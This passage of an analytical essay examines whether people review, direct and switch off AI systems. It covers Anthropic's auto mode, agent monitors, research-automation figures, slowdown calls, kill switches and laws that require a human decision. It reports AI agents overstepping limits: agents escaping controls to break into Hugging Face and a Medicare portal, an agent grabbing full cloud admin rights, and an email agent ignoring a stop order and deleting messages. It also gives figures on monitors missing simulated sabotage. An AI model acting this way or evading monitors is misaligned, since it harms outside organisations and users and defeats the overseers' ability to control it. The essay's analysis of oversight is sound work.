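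At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people still looked at about two thirds of the changes. The share at Anthropic may be higher, because it has more reason to worry about what goes into its models, or lower, because it relies on agents more heavily.

Some employees say they have lost track of the work. One engineer told colleagues that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only an anecdote, but it describes someone who approved work and could not explain it afterwards. People were expected to prevent this by refusing to let AI systems act on their own.

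Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. By mid-2026, many of its staff thought Claude had already reached that point. The prediction that people will review what AI builds has held in the weak sense that people at Anthropic still do some review. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has also held in the strong sense that a person understands each change before accepting it.

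### Thirty thousand agents

Reading code afterwards doesn't determine who approves an agent's actions while it works. Anthropic uses auto mode by default internally, so that mode's second model usually approves them. Two Anthropic employees told Simon Willison in the summer of 2026 that "almost every single person uses auto mode" there. They argued that it was safer than an average human reviewer. In the company's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

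Willison accepted that constant prompts don't make people safe, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack in which an agent follows the instructions for an outside software package and runs a second program, which steals data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it. An agent that helps build AI models will often install other people's software, so the example applies equally to AI laboratories.

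Anthropic has described three internal actions that auto mode blocked. Two were attempts to shut down processes across its training cluster and to publish an internal report. In the third, Anthropic's agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing information and chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the company's cloud account. According to Anthropic, the agent then found a safer way or asked the user in each case.

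The billing case is small, but it shows how an agent can get much more power than anyone meant to grant. A person shown the request might have noticed the mismatch, or might have seen an unfamiliar role name and clicked "yes".

There are too many agents for people to approve every action in practice. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Reviewing each decision for ten seconds would have taken more than 17,000 people working full time.

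A separate system reviews what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a person. The low rate of blocks is reassuring only if the monitor is good at recognizing harm, because a monitor that missed most harmful actions would also block very few.

On this platform, the prediction that a person would approve what AI systems do has failed completely for single actions. The work there is more serious than most of the coding that other companies give to agents, and Anthropic regularly warns about the dangers of AI. Anthropic kept some control by building a system that checks every action, but that system decides without a person in the loop.

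### Who directs the research

Besides writing code, building a model requires deciding which ideas to try, interpreting the results and choosing what goes into the next training run. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of this work Claude does, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The company assigned levels by examining Slack messages and other internal records. The table uses Mint's account of the scale, and the share for AL3 is the difference between the two figures Anthropic gave.

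| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI at all up to limited help | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, plans the work, tests a solution and puts it to use without a person | None of the work measured |

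In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise to a quarter came within about five months. The index therefore records a rapid move from AL3, where a person is usually still close enough to correct each part, to AL4, where the person is on the loop. However, Anthropic graded its own work, and an outsider might see a task that "AI leads" in one team's Slack messages as more like collaboration.

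OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The typical researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

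People still stepped in often. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which is good evidence that researchers didn't simply leave the agents to work alone. OpenAI doesn't give an exact figure, but unless the share was far above half, agents finished a substantial minority of these tasks without any correction. Most interventions were probably meant to make the work succeed, as they were among Claude Code's users, so they don't show that people were watching for danger.

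OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its data offer some support, since high-level planning accounted for a tiny fraction of the text agents produced. But planning takes fewer words than programming, and one sentence can change what a team works on for months, so the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

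Agents have also replaced some of the contact between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. When researchers take their problems to an agent, fewer colleagues have a chance to notice something odd.

#### Refusal or inability

People still choose the goals. This would support the prediction if they were refusing to let AI choose, but the laboratories give a different reason. Anthropic says that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals, and describes human judgment as an advantage "for now". OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would still work under human supervision.

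Anthropic has tested how much of the research process Claude can take over. In one project, agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed roughly 23% of the gap, while the agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97%.

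The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, on a question about AI safety, the researchers let agents choose the experiments as soon as agents were able to, and showed no sign of wanting to keep that decision for themselves.

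A second test measured judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. On these figures, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers were taking unhelpful detours in over two thirds of cases. Researchers presumably go wrong less often than that, so there is still a practical reason to leave them in charge.

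The prediction that AI would not design and build its successor without people has held so far, but it has barely been tested, because people still choose what to work on and AI does that badly. People handed over coding, debugging and running experiments within a year or two of AI becoming good at them, so the prediction may well fail if AI also becomes good at choosing what to work on.

### How much faster the work now goes

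On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, based on staff interviews and internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, which was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

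METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that extra help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. On this estimate, AI's help with its own development has become a large part of the reason it is improving, which fits the broad definition of recursive self-improvement.

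People remained in control of Anthropic's AI development and used AI mostly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had replied to informal polls without much thought, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

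Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, writing that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster too. He may be right, but the cuts leave the public dependent on the judgment of METR's researchers, who admit to doubts about how to read the data.

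The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Anthropic has a policy that ties its safeguards to how capable its models are and how fast they improve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against the policy. Setting a threshold in advance is the closest a laboratory comes to predicting its own restraint, but the threshold's value depends on what the company does when it reaches it.

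### Calls to slow down

METR's researchers were still at Anthropic when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026. He called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Five days later, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its research.

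A few days earlier, OpenAI had also described how AI was speeding up its research, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post on the dangers of that acceleration. Pachocki wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

Both men work at companies that had already let AI take over much of the building of AI. If people had refused at the start, as the prediction implied, the two men would have had little to slow. They may still turn out to be an example of people taking freedom back from AI systems when necessary. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and it promises to slow or stop again if it cannot make a system safe enough.

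OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a wider slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it. Ghaffary describes less agreement among the supporters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax".

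Amodei's critics can fairly ask why Anthropic doesn't slow down by itself. The company had said in *When AI builds itself* that it could pause at once, but that this would mainly change which laboratory is ahead, and that everyone might be less safe if less careful developers caught up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and each could verify that the others had stopped.

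A pause in AI development would be difficult to verify. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built ways of checking each other's compliance with arms agreements, but Anthropic notes that this took decades and says, "We don't have that long". An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

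A promise with these conditions is hard to prove false. As long as no means of verification exists, Anthropic can keep letting Claude do more of its research without breaking the promise. Meanwhile, the promise offers little protection to anyone who counted on people to refuse, because the company has said in effect that it will not refuse alone.

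## Switching an AI system off

Switching off an AI system should be easier than arranging a pause that depends on rivals pausing too, because its operator doesn't need a competitor's consent. For decades people have cited the ability to switch AI off as a reason not to worry much about it, and in the summer of 2026 several companies had cause to try doing so.

### From Turing to the power cord

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) considered what would follow if machines came to think better than people. He thought people would feel humbled even if they could keep such machines in their place, for instance by cutting the power at well-chosen moments. He didn't predict that anyone would do this.

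Barack Obama's version comes from a 2016 interview with WIRED. Joi Ito of MIT had said that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could monitor when these were likely to come. Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord" who would yank it out of the wall on seeing that general AI was about to arrive. He was joking, but in the same interview he spoke seriously about the danger that hostile groups or states would use self-teaching programs to break into systems such as those that control nuclear missiles. Someone standing by a power cord in the United States could not stop a program that an enemy was running elsewhere.

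The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was more serious about unplugging AI. When Rowe, in *The world's most famous scientist on why we shouldn't fear the robots*, asked him in 2017 which worries about AI were reasonable, he called himself "completely fearless". Elon Musk feared that AI would turn people into pets, Tyson said, "but I can unplug AI!" He laughed too, but added that he could take steps to get AI out of his house and that in practice he wasn't worried. He seems to have been picturing a household device. In the same answer he welcomed medical programs that find treatments no doctor would have dreamed of. A patient can stop using such a program, but will have trouble telling when to do so.

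Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, said at the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018) that robots would not hurt people, because customers would scrap or return any that did, or somebody would sue. Events can test this forecast, which is most plausible for a product whose faults the buyer can see. Tyson, who was hosting, made a contrary forecast when he called the public's acceptance of driverless airport trams "real and irreversible", since nobody was going to ask for a human driver back. He offered this as reassurance, but it implies that people won't take back control once they are comfortable without it.

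By 2023 the claim was familiar enough to have a slogan. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a post about how AI might defeat humanity, summarized the objections of several skeptics as "Just turn the computer off, bro". The skeptics included the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the writer Michael Shermer. The wording is the post's own and is probably unfair to them.

The post answers with a story in which an AI adviser helps run a company that doesn't understand it, and secretly installs copies of itself at rival companies. Some organizations shut their advisers down when they become frightening, and then fall behind competitors that kept theirs. Later the people monitoring the systems see only false readings, as Iranian technicians did when the Stuxnet virus attacked their nuclear plant at Natanz. An invented story can't show that any of this is likely, but it shows that a working switch can fail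 to help for different reasons. One reader objected that the AI in the story wins only because people have given it factories and drones, and that people who keep control of dangerous equipment never reach that stage. This objection no longer depends mainly on the switch, but once again on people not handing over control in the first place.

Tyson had changed his position by 17 March 2026, when he hosted the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). One panelist, Nate Soares, was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticized. Soares wanted a treaty against building superintelligence, by which he meant AI better than the best humans at every mental task. Tyson closed the evening by agreeing. He called that branch of AI lethal, said "No one should build it", and said everyone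 needed to agree to that by treaty.

In 2017 he had expected people to deal with a troublesome AI after it arrived, but now he wanted them to refuse it before it existed. He still expected them to succeed. He had "some confidence" that governments would negotiate as the danger became more real, as he thought they had when they understood what a nuclear exchange would do. This new prediction of refusal was more demanding, because it depended on every capable country holding back and not just on a man in his own house. He remained relaxed about ordinary AI. "We're all fine with that," he said of people letting navigation software choose their route with no human in the loop.

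Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, kept to the older view, at least for consumer products. He forecast that by 2030 everyone would have an AI assistant that works through the night on whatever its owner cares about, "and you can turn it off if you don't like it". Soares had heard many such assurances. People used to tell him that nobody would be dumb enough to put a dangerous AI on the internet, he recalled, and when he had answered that, that nobody would be dumb enough to train AI systems to run autonomously. (The American Museum of Natural History's transcript puts these lines in Schmidt's mouth, but the exchange around them makes it fairly clear that Soares was speaking.)

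### What it takes to pull the plug

Four conditions have to hold before anybody switches off a system that is doing harm. Someone has to notice the harm, and someone has to be able to stop the system. That person also needs the authority to stop it and has to be willing to accept the consequences, which may be lost money, lost work or angry customers. Obama's imaginary guard easily meets all four conditions, because he sees the trouble coming, sits next to the power cord, has the president's approval and would lose only a computer.

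The conditions also have to be met in time. Let *n* be the time it takes to notice, *d* the time to decide, including getting permission and accepting the cost, and *s* the time to carry the decision out. If the system needs a time *h* to do its damage, the switch prevents that damage only when

*n* + *d* + *s* < *h*

For example, if a system takes three days to do its damage and nobody notices for nine, even an immediate decision to switch it off comes six days after the damage is done. Switching it off may still be worthwhile, because that prevents any further harm. But the safety argument depends on the switch stopping harmful actions that a reviewer missed, so switching the system off after the harm supports the argument only partly.

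### Harm that the owner discovered late

From 11 to 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a test of their hacking ability. It then moved to contain them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says the agents escaped their intended controls and worked together. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

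OpenAI owned these agents, had the right to stop them, and acted when it learned of the attack. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. In the formula, *n* alone was three times as long as *h*.

Hugging Face knew sooner that something was wrong, but it could not switch off another company's agents. People who claim that an AI system can be unplugged usually assume that whoever notices the trouble can also shut the system down. Here the agents' owner had that ability, but it did not discover that the matter concerned it until four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. As agents do more of their work on other people's systems, it will become common for one party to notice the trouble and another to have the ability to stop it, since the damage will tend to show up first somewhere other than at the company that runs the agent.

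Another incident that summer took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people. The company learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September.

Even if OpenAI found out on August 1, the access had gone unrecognized for more than six weeks. The government learned of it 84 days after it happened, and at least ten days after OpenAI did. Until then, officials could not check what had happened, tighten their own defenses, or ask OpenAI to stop anything. For weeks OpenAI was in the position of Wiener's operator, who doesn't know when to use the switch. The officials, who had the most reason to want it used, were in that position longer.

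### The pauses of 2026

The prediction was right that companies would stop some work once they knew. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra*, the company's own account, says its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

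At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. On 31 August, it reported that in response it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, this time on a much larger scale. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, which the company's restrictions should have prevented, and OpenAI ended the run. By 25 September it had announced that it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. (Inference means running a finished model, and tool use lets the model act as an agent.) The Associated Press linked the pause to the agents that had probed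 government websites over the summer. The two explanations are compatible, because the company disclosed the website incidents only hours before the news of the pause.

Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

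The company's decision to shelve that model is the clearest success for the prediction, because all four conditions held before any customer could use it. The company's testers noticed the problem, the company still controlled the model, no outsider had a say in the decision, and the company gave up a release it had planned for the following month. Someone who argued in 2016 that a company would not release an AI it knew to be disobedient could fairly cite this case.

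The pauses are somewhat weaker evidence, partly because they were short. The August pause in training lasted two weeks, and on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. The company may have fixed its problems quickly, or it may have been willing to accept only a delay too short to do it much harm. The September incident, in which an agent again got around the company's restrictions within a month of the restart, makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

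According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would end the September pause and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. No outside body has to agree that the safeguards are good enough. Because the company needs nobody's permission, it can easily begin a pause, but nobody can hold it to one.

The two laboratories also mostly stopped work that customers had never seen. A company that suspends a training run loses time and computing power, but it doesn't take anything away from the people who use its products.

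### Stops that were hard or did not last

OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT in 2025. It removed the model on 7 August, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and some spoke of losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and only retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI was replacing a product, not shutting down a threat, so nobody had to notice any danger. It would probably have resisted the complaints if GPT-4o had been attacking other companies. Still, the case shows one way that the downsides of switching a system off can grow while it is in use. OpenAI had the means and the authority to switch GPT-4o off, but it gave in to the complaints.

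Greiner had described the same attachment at the museum in 2018. Soldiers brought her company a bomb-disposal robot that had been blown to pieces and refused a replacement. They wanted the same robot, which they had named Scooby-Doo, because it had gone on missions with them. An audience member asked the panel that evening whether it would be murder to pull the plug on a sentient machine that was trying to kill you. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that the police may already use force against a human who attempts murder, so being conscious would not give a machine the right to do as it liked. His answer is less helpful for a machine that is merely bad for the users who love it, which is closer to how critics saw GPT-4o.

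The US military was already using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks when the two sides disagreed over the terms of use. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either, but wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. The government also labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

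An official who thought Claude was about to do something terrible could presumably have cut off access the same day. The government expected to need six months to give up the system without losing the work it did. When an organization has rebuilt its work around an AI model, replacing the model may take much longer than cutting off access, and the people in charge will be tempted to take the slow route unless the danger is obvious. The lawsuit shows that even a president's authority can be uncertain when the system belongs to a private company and the order rests on disputed legal powers.

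The dispute also fits the prediction poorly in another respect. The government was willing to switch off an AI system because its maker insisted on limits, not because the system had misbehaved.

In the same month, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems follow their users' intentions, had trouble stopping her own agent. She had connected OpenClaw, the personal agent with the regular "heartbeat", to her email and told it to check with her before acting. By her account on X, the agent lost that instruction when it condensed a long session to save space, and it began deleting her messages. She noticed at once and told it from her phone to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

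Yue noticed the problem, owned the machine, and had every reason to act, but she couldn't stop the agent from where she was standing. Obama's joke was sound practical advice in her case, because she needed to be close to the power cord. The harm was small, and one person's experience is little evidence of how often this happens. But she knew more about such risks than nearly any other user, and she had still set up an agent that she could stop quickly only by going to another room.

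### Which condition failed

The table adds Knight Capital, whose staff took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program in 2012.

| Case | Did someone notice in time? | Could they stop it? | Did they have the authority? | Did they accept the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | They saw the trades but not the cause | Not quickly | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | No danger to notice | Yes | Yes | **No**, until February 2026 |
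| Claude in the US military, 2026 | No misbehavior to notice | Yes, but replacing it would take months | Disputed in court | Only if spread over six months |
| Yue's email agent, February 2026 | Yes | **Not from her phone** | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | **No**, more than six weeks late | Untested | Yes | Untested |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | **No**, a week after it ended | Yes, once OpenAI knew | Yes | Yes |
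| Training pauses, August and September 2026 | Only after incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes, for weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who predicted that humans would switch off a harmful AI system mostly meant that humans would be willing to. They thought it absurd that anyone would watch a machine do serious harm and leave it running, and on this they have been largely right. When a system was plainly misbehaving and its owner knew, the owner tried to stop it. The owners who hesitated over the cost had systems that nobody had caught attacking anything.

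The prediction did worse on the parts its supporters took for granted. In the two most serious cases of 2026, the owner did not notice what the agents were doing until they had finished. Any list of known incidents understates this problem because it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

Knowing about an incident also did not always lead to a prompt and general stop. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack in July and the Medicare access in August. It paused narrower parts of its work and strengthened its controls, but its broadest pause came only after another agent broke its restrictions on 20 September. Stopping only as much as the latest incident seems to require is much like the habit for which the SEC criticized Knight.

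### Building a switch

By September 2026 these incidents had drawn general interest to kill switches. President Trump said that people would "always have something to stop them", which he described as "a little gear. Boom." Axios pointed out that no such switch exists. A company can turn off a single server, but a powerful AI system runs on many machines at once, so "there's no single plug to pull." In the companies' plans, one system looks for suspicious behavior, another stops the agent, and others cut off whatever it needs to keep going.

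Under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. If the agent seems to be doing something dangerous, the monitor alerts the staff on duty. They must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under OpenAI's rule, staff who are still looking for the cause after half an hour have to stop the agent before they continue, whereas Knight's technicians left their program trading while they looked. Leaving the agent running past that limit is now a breach of duty, where it used to be the easiest course. At the rate Knight was losing money, it would still have lost about $300 million in half an hour.

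OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the team would have had ample time even with the full 30 minutes. But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied in detail, and that kind of test doesn't measure how many false alarms the monitor would raise on an ordinary day. Staff who dismiss dozens of harmless alerts may grow careless, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts.

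Anthropic has worked harder to find out whether AI monitors can detect sabotage at all. For a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught only eight every time, and caught the other 12 on some runs but not others.

The headline result, that the monitoring caught half of the attacks, is generous because it counts an attack as caught if even one run in ten detected it. A real attack may be checked only once. The chance of catching a randomly chosen attack on a single run was between 23% and 47%, depending on whether each of the twelve uncertain attacks was caught once or nine times in ten runs. Anthropic designed these attacks to be hard to spot, so the figures describe a system that is trying not to be stopped, which is the case that matters most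 for the safety argument, rather than everyday misbehavior. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, some of which it has since fixed.

Other products can stop an agent but rely on someone else to notice that it needs stopping. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent would need to reach other systems. This would have been useful to Yue because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction. By MuleSoft's own account, the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

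OpenAI ultimately wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", so that no person has to decide. Futures exchanges already relied on automatic pauses by the 2010 Flash Crash. Schmidt expected something similar for AI in general when he told the museum audience that AI would control AI. An automatic switch can be much faster than a person, and fatigue or concern about customers doesn't affect it. But the original assurance was that humans would pull the plug, which comforted people because they had to trust only themselves. With an automatic switch they also have to trust the monitor, and Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of how far a monitor can be trusted against an agent that hides what it does.

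The most drastic proposal came in 2024, before any of these incidents. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggested building advanced AI chips that run only with a valid license. Nobody would then have to find or reach a system to stop it, because its chips would stop working when the license ran out. Versions of the technology exist, though the think tank says they would need hardening against determined attempts to get around them. Countries with access to such chips would also have to agree that every cutting-edge chip should have the mechanism. Someone would then need the power to refuse a renewal and the willingness to use it, even though this would also stop everything else the chips were running.

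## Decisions people have kept for themselves

People have often declined to let AI systems act on their own in medicine, employment and nuclear command. Fields like these provide the best evidence for the predictions that people would refuse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest argument for expecting people to keep decisions for themselves in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades, and they think people can stay in control of it. They call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription, and events can refute only the description and the prediction.

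### Why costly errors slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Almost none involved modern AI, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked factors. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because it is harder to foresee how a more complex model will fail.

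Their example is a tool the company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted.

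This is better evidence that modern AI spreads slowly than that people keep decisions for themselves, because a court or an insurer can follow a simple formula without questioning it, just as it can a complicated one.

The essay's other main argument is that a company that controls its AI badly will make expensive mistakes, and that regulators can punish mistakes that the market doesn't. Among developers of self-driving cars, Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, Cruise lost its license and fell behind, and the more careful Waymo leads. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference. Cruise's loss of its license is a clear case of people taking autonomy back from a machine. But Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so after two decades of caution people did hand over a task in which errors can be fatal.

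Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every action an AI takes. They regard that as an extreme form of oversight, in which the reviewer usually either approves actions without really checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. Bengio's group and Gwern said much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep control by other means, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic circuit breakers, and that more and more human jobs will consist of this work. The spread of auto-approve therefore isn't evidence against their prediction. Their analysis excludes military AI.

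Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul. In the published version, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he proposes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person.

Narayanan's evidence is about reliability, which he distinguishes from capability. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time at the same 70% of tasks, and a company can safely give it those. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody has to check everything. An agent of the second kind would complete ten tasks in a row less than 3% of the time. His team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, the ability to recognize one's own failures, and how recoverable those failures are. Over about two years of model releases from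 three leading companies, capability rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

If Narayanan is right, people are keeping control of high-stakes work mainly because agents aren't good enough, and they may give up that control when agents improve. He hopes reliability will keep rising. People may already be giving up control at Anthropic, where general-purpose agents work on the systems that train its models and a monitor, not a person, approves each action.

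Arvind Narayanan also expects people to stay involved because somebody must answer for the result. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and being accountable for it. AI has compressed the building stage and, he says, the other two have grown. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that today's companies may need a person to blame, but that companies designed around AI could do without much of the human judgment.

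In his keynote, Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, however well the systems behaved. He thinks avoiding it will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work, so he is calling for people to refuse more than predicting that they will. He doesn't welcome every refusal, however. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, repeated that people and organizations limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do, but criticized resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

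### The doctor's signature

American pharmacists may dispense a prescription drug only if a licensed practitioner has prescribed it. An AI system can suggest the drug and fill in the form, but a clinician has to sign. Since January 2025, California has also required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary.

Regulators have allowed exceptions for narrow tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and reports a result without a specialist interpreting the image. Patients who test positive then see an eye doctor, who can correct a false alarm, but patients the program wrongly clears may not see an eye doctor until much later.

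Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a trial with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews certain prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system acts alone. The trial covers only renewals, where a doctor has already decided that the patient should take the drug. Even so, it shows how much of the restraint in medicine depends on law, because a company was ready to do without a doctor's signature once a state was willing to relax the rule.

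People who predicted a rapid handover in medicine have also been wrong. Around 2016, Geoffrey Hinton forecast that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown even as they have enthusiastically adopted AI. Hospitals have kept their radiologists, though employment figures don't measure how closely radiologists examine scans that software has already read.

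### Laws that require a person

European law has limited fully automated decisions since before today's AI models existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan.

The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In those cases a human reviews the automated decision only afterwards, and only if someone asks.

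The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could have an employee click "confirm" on whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides.

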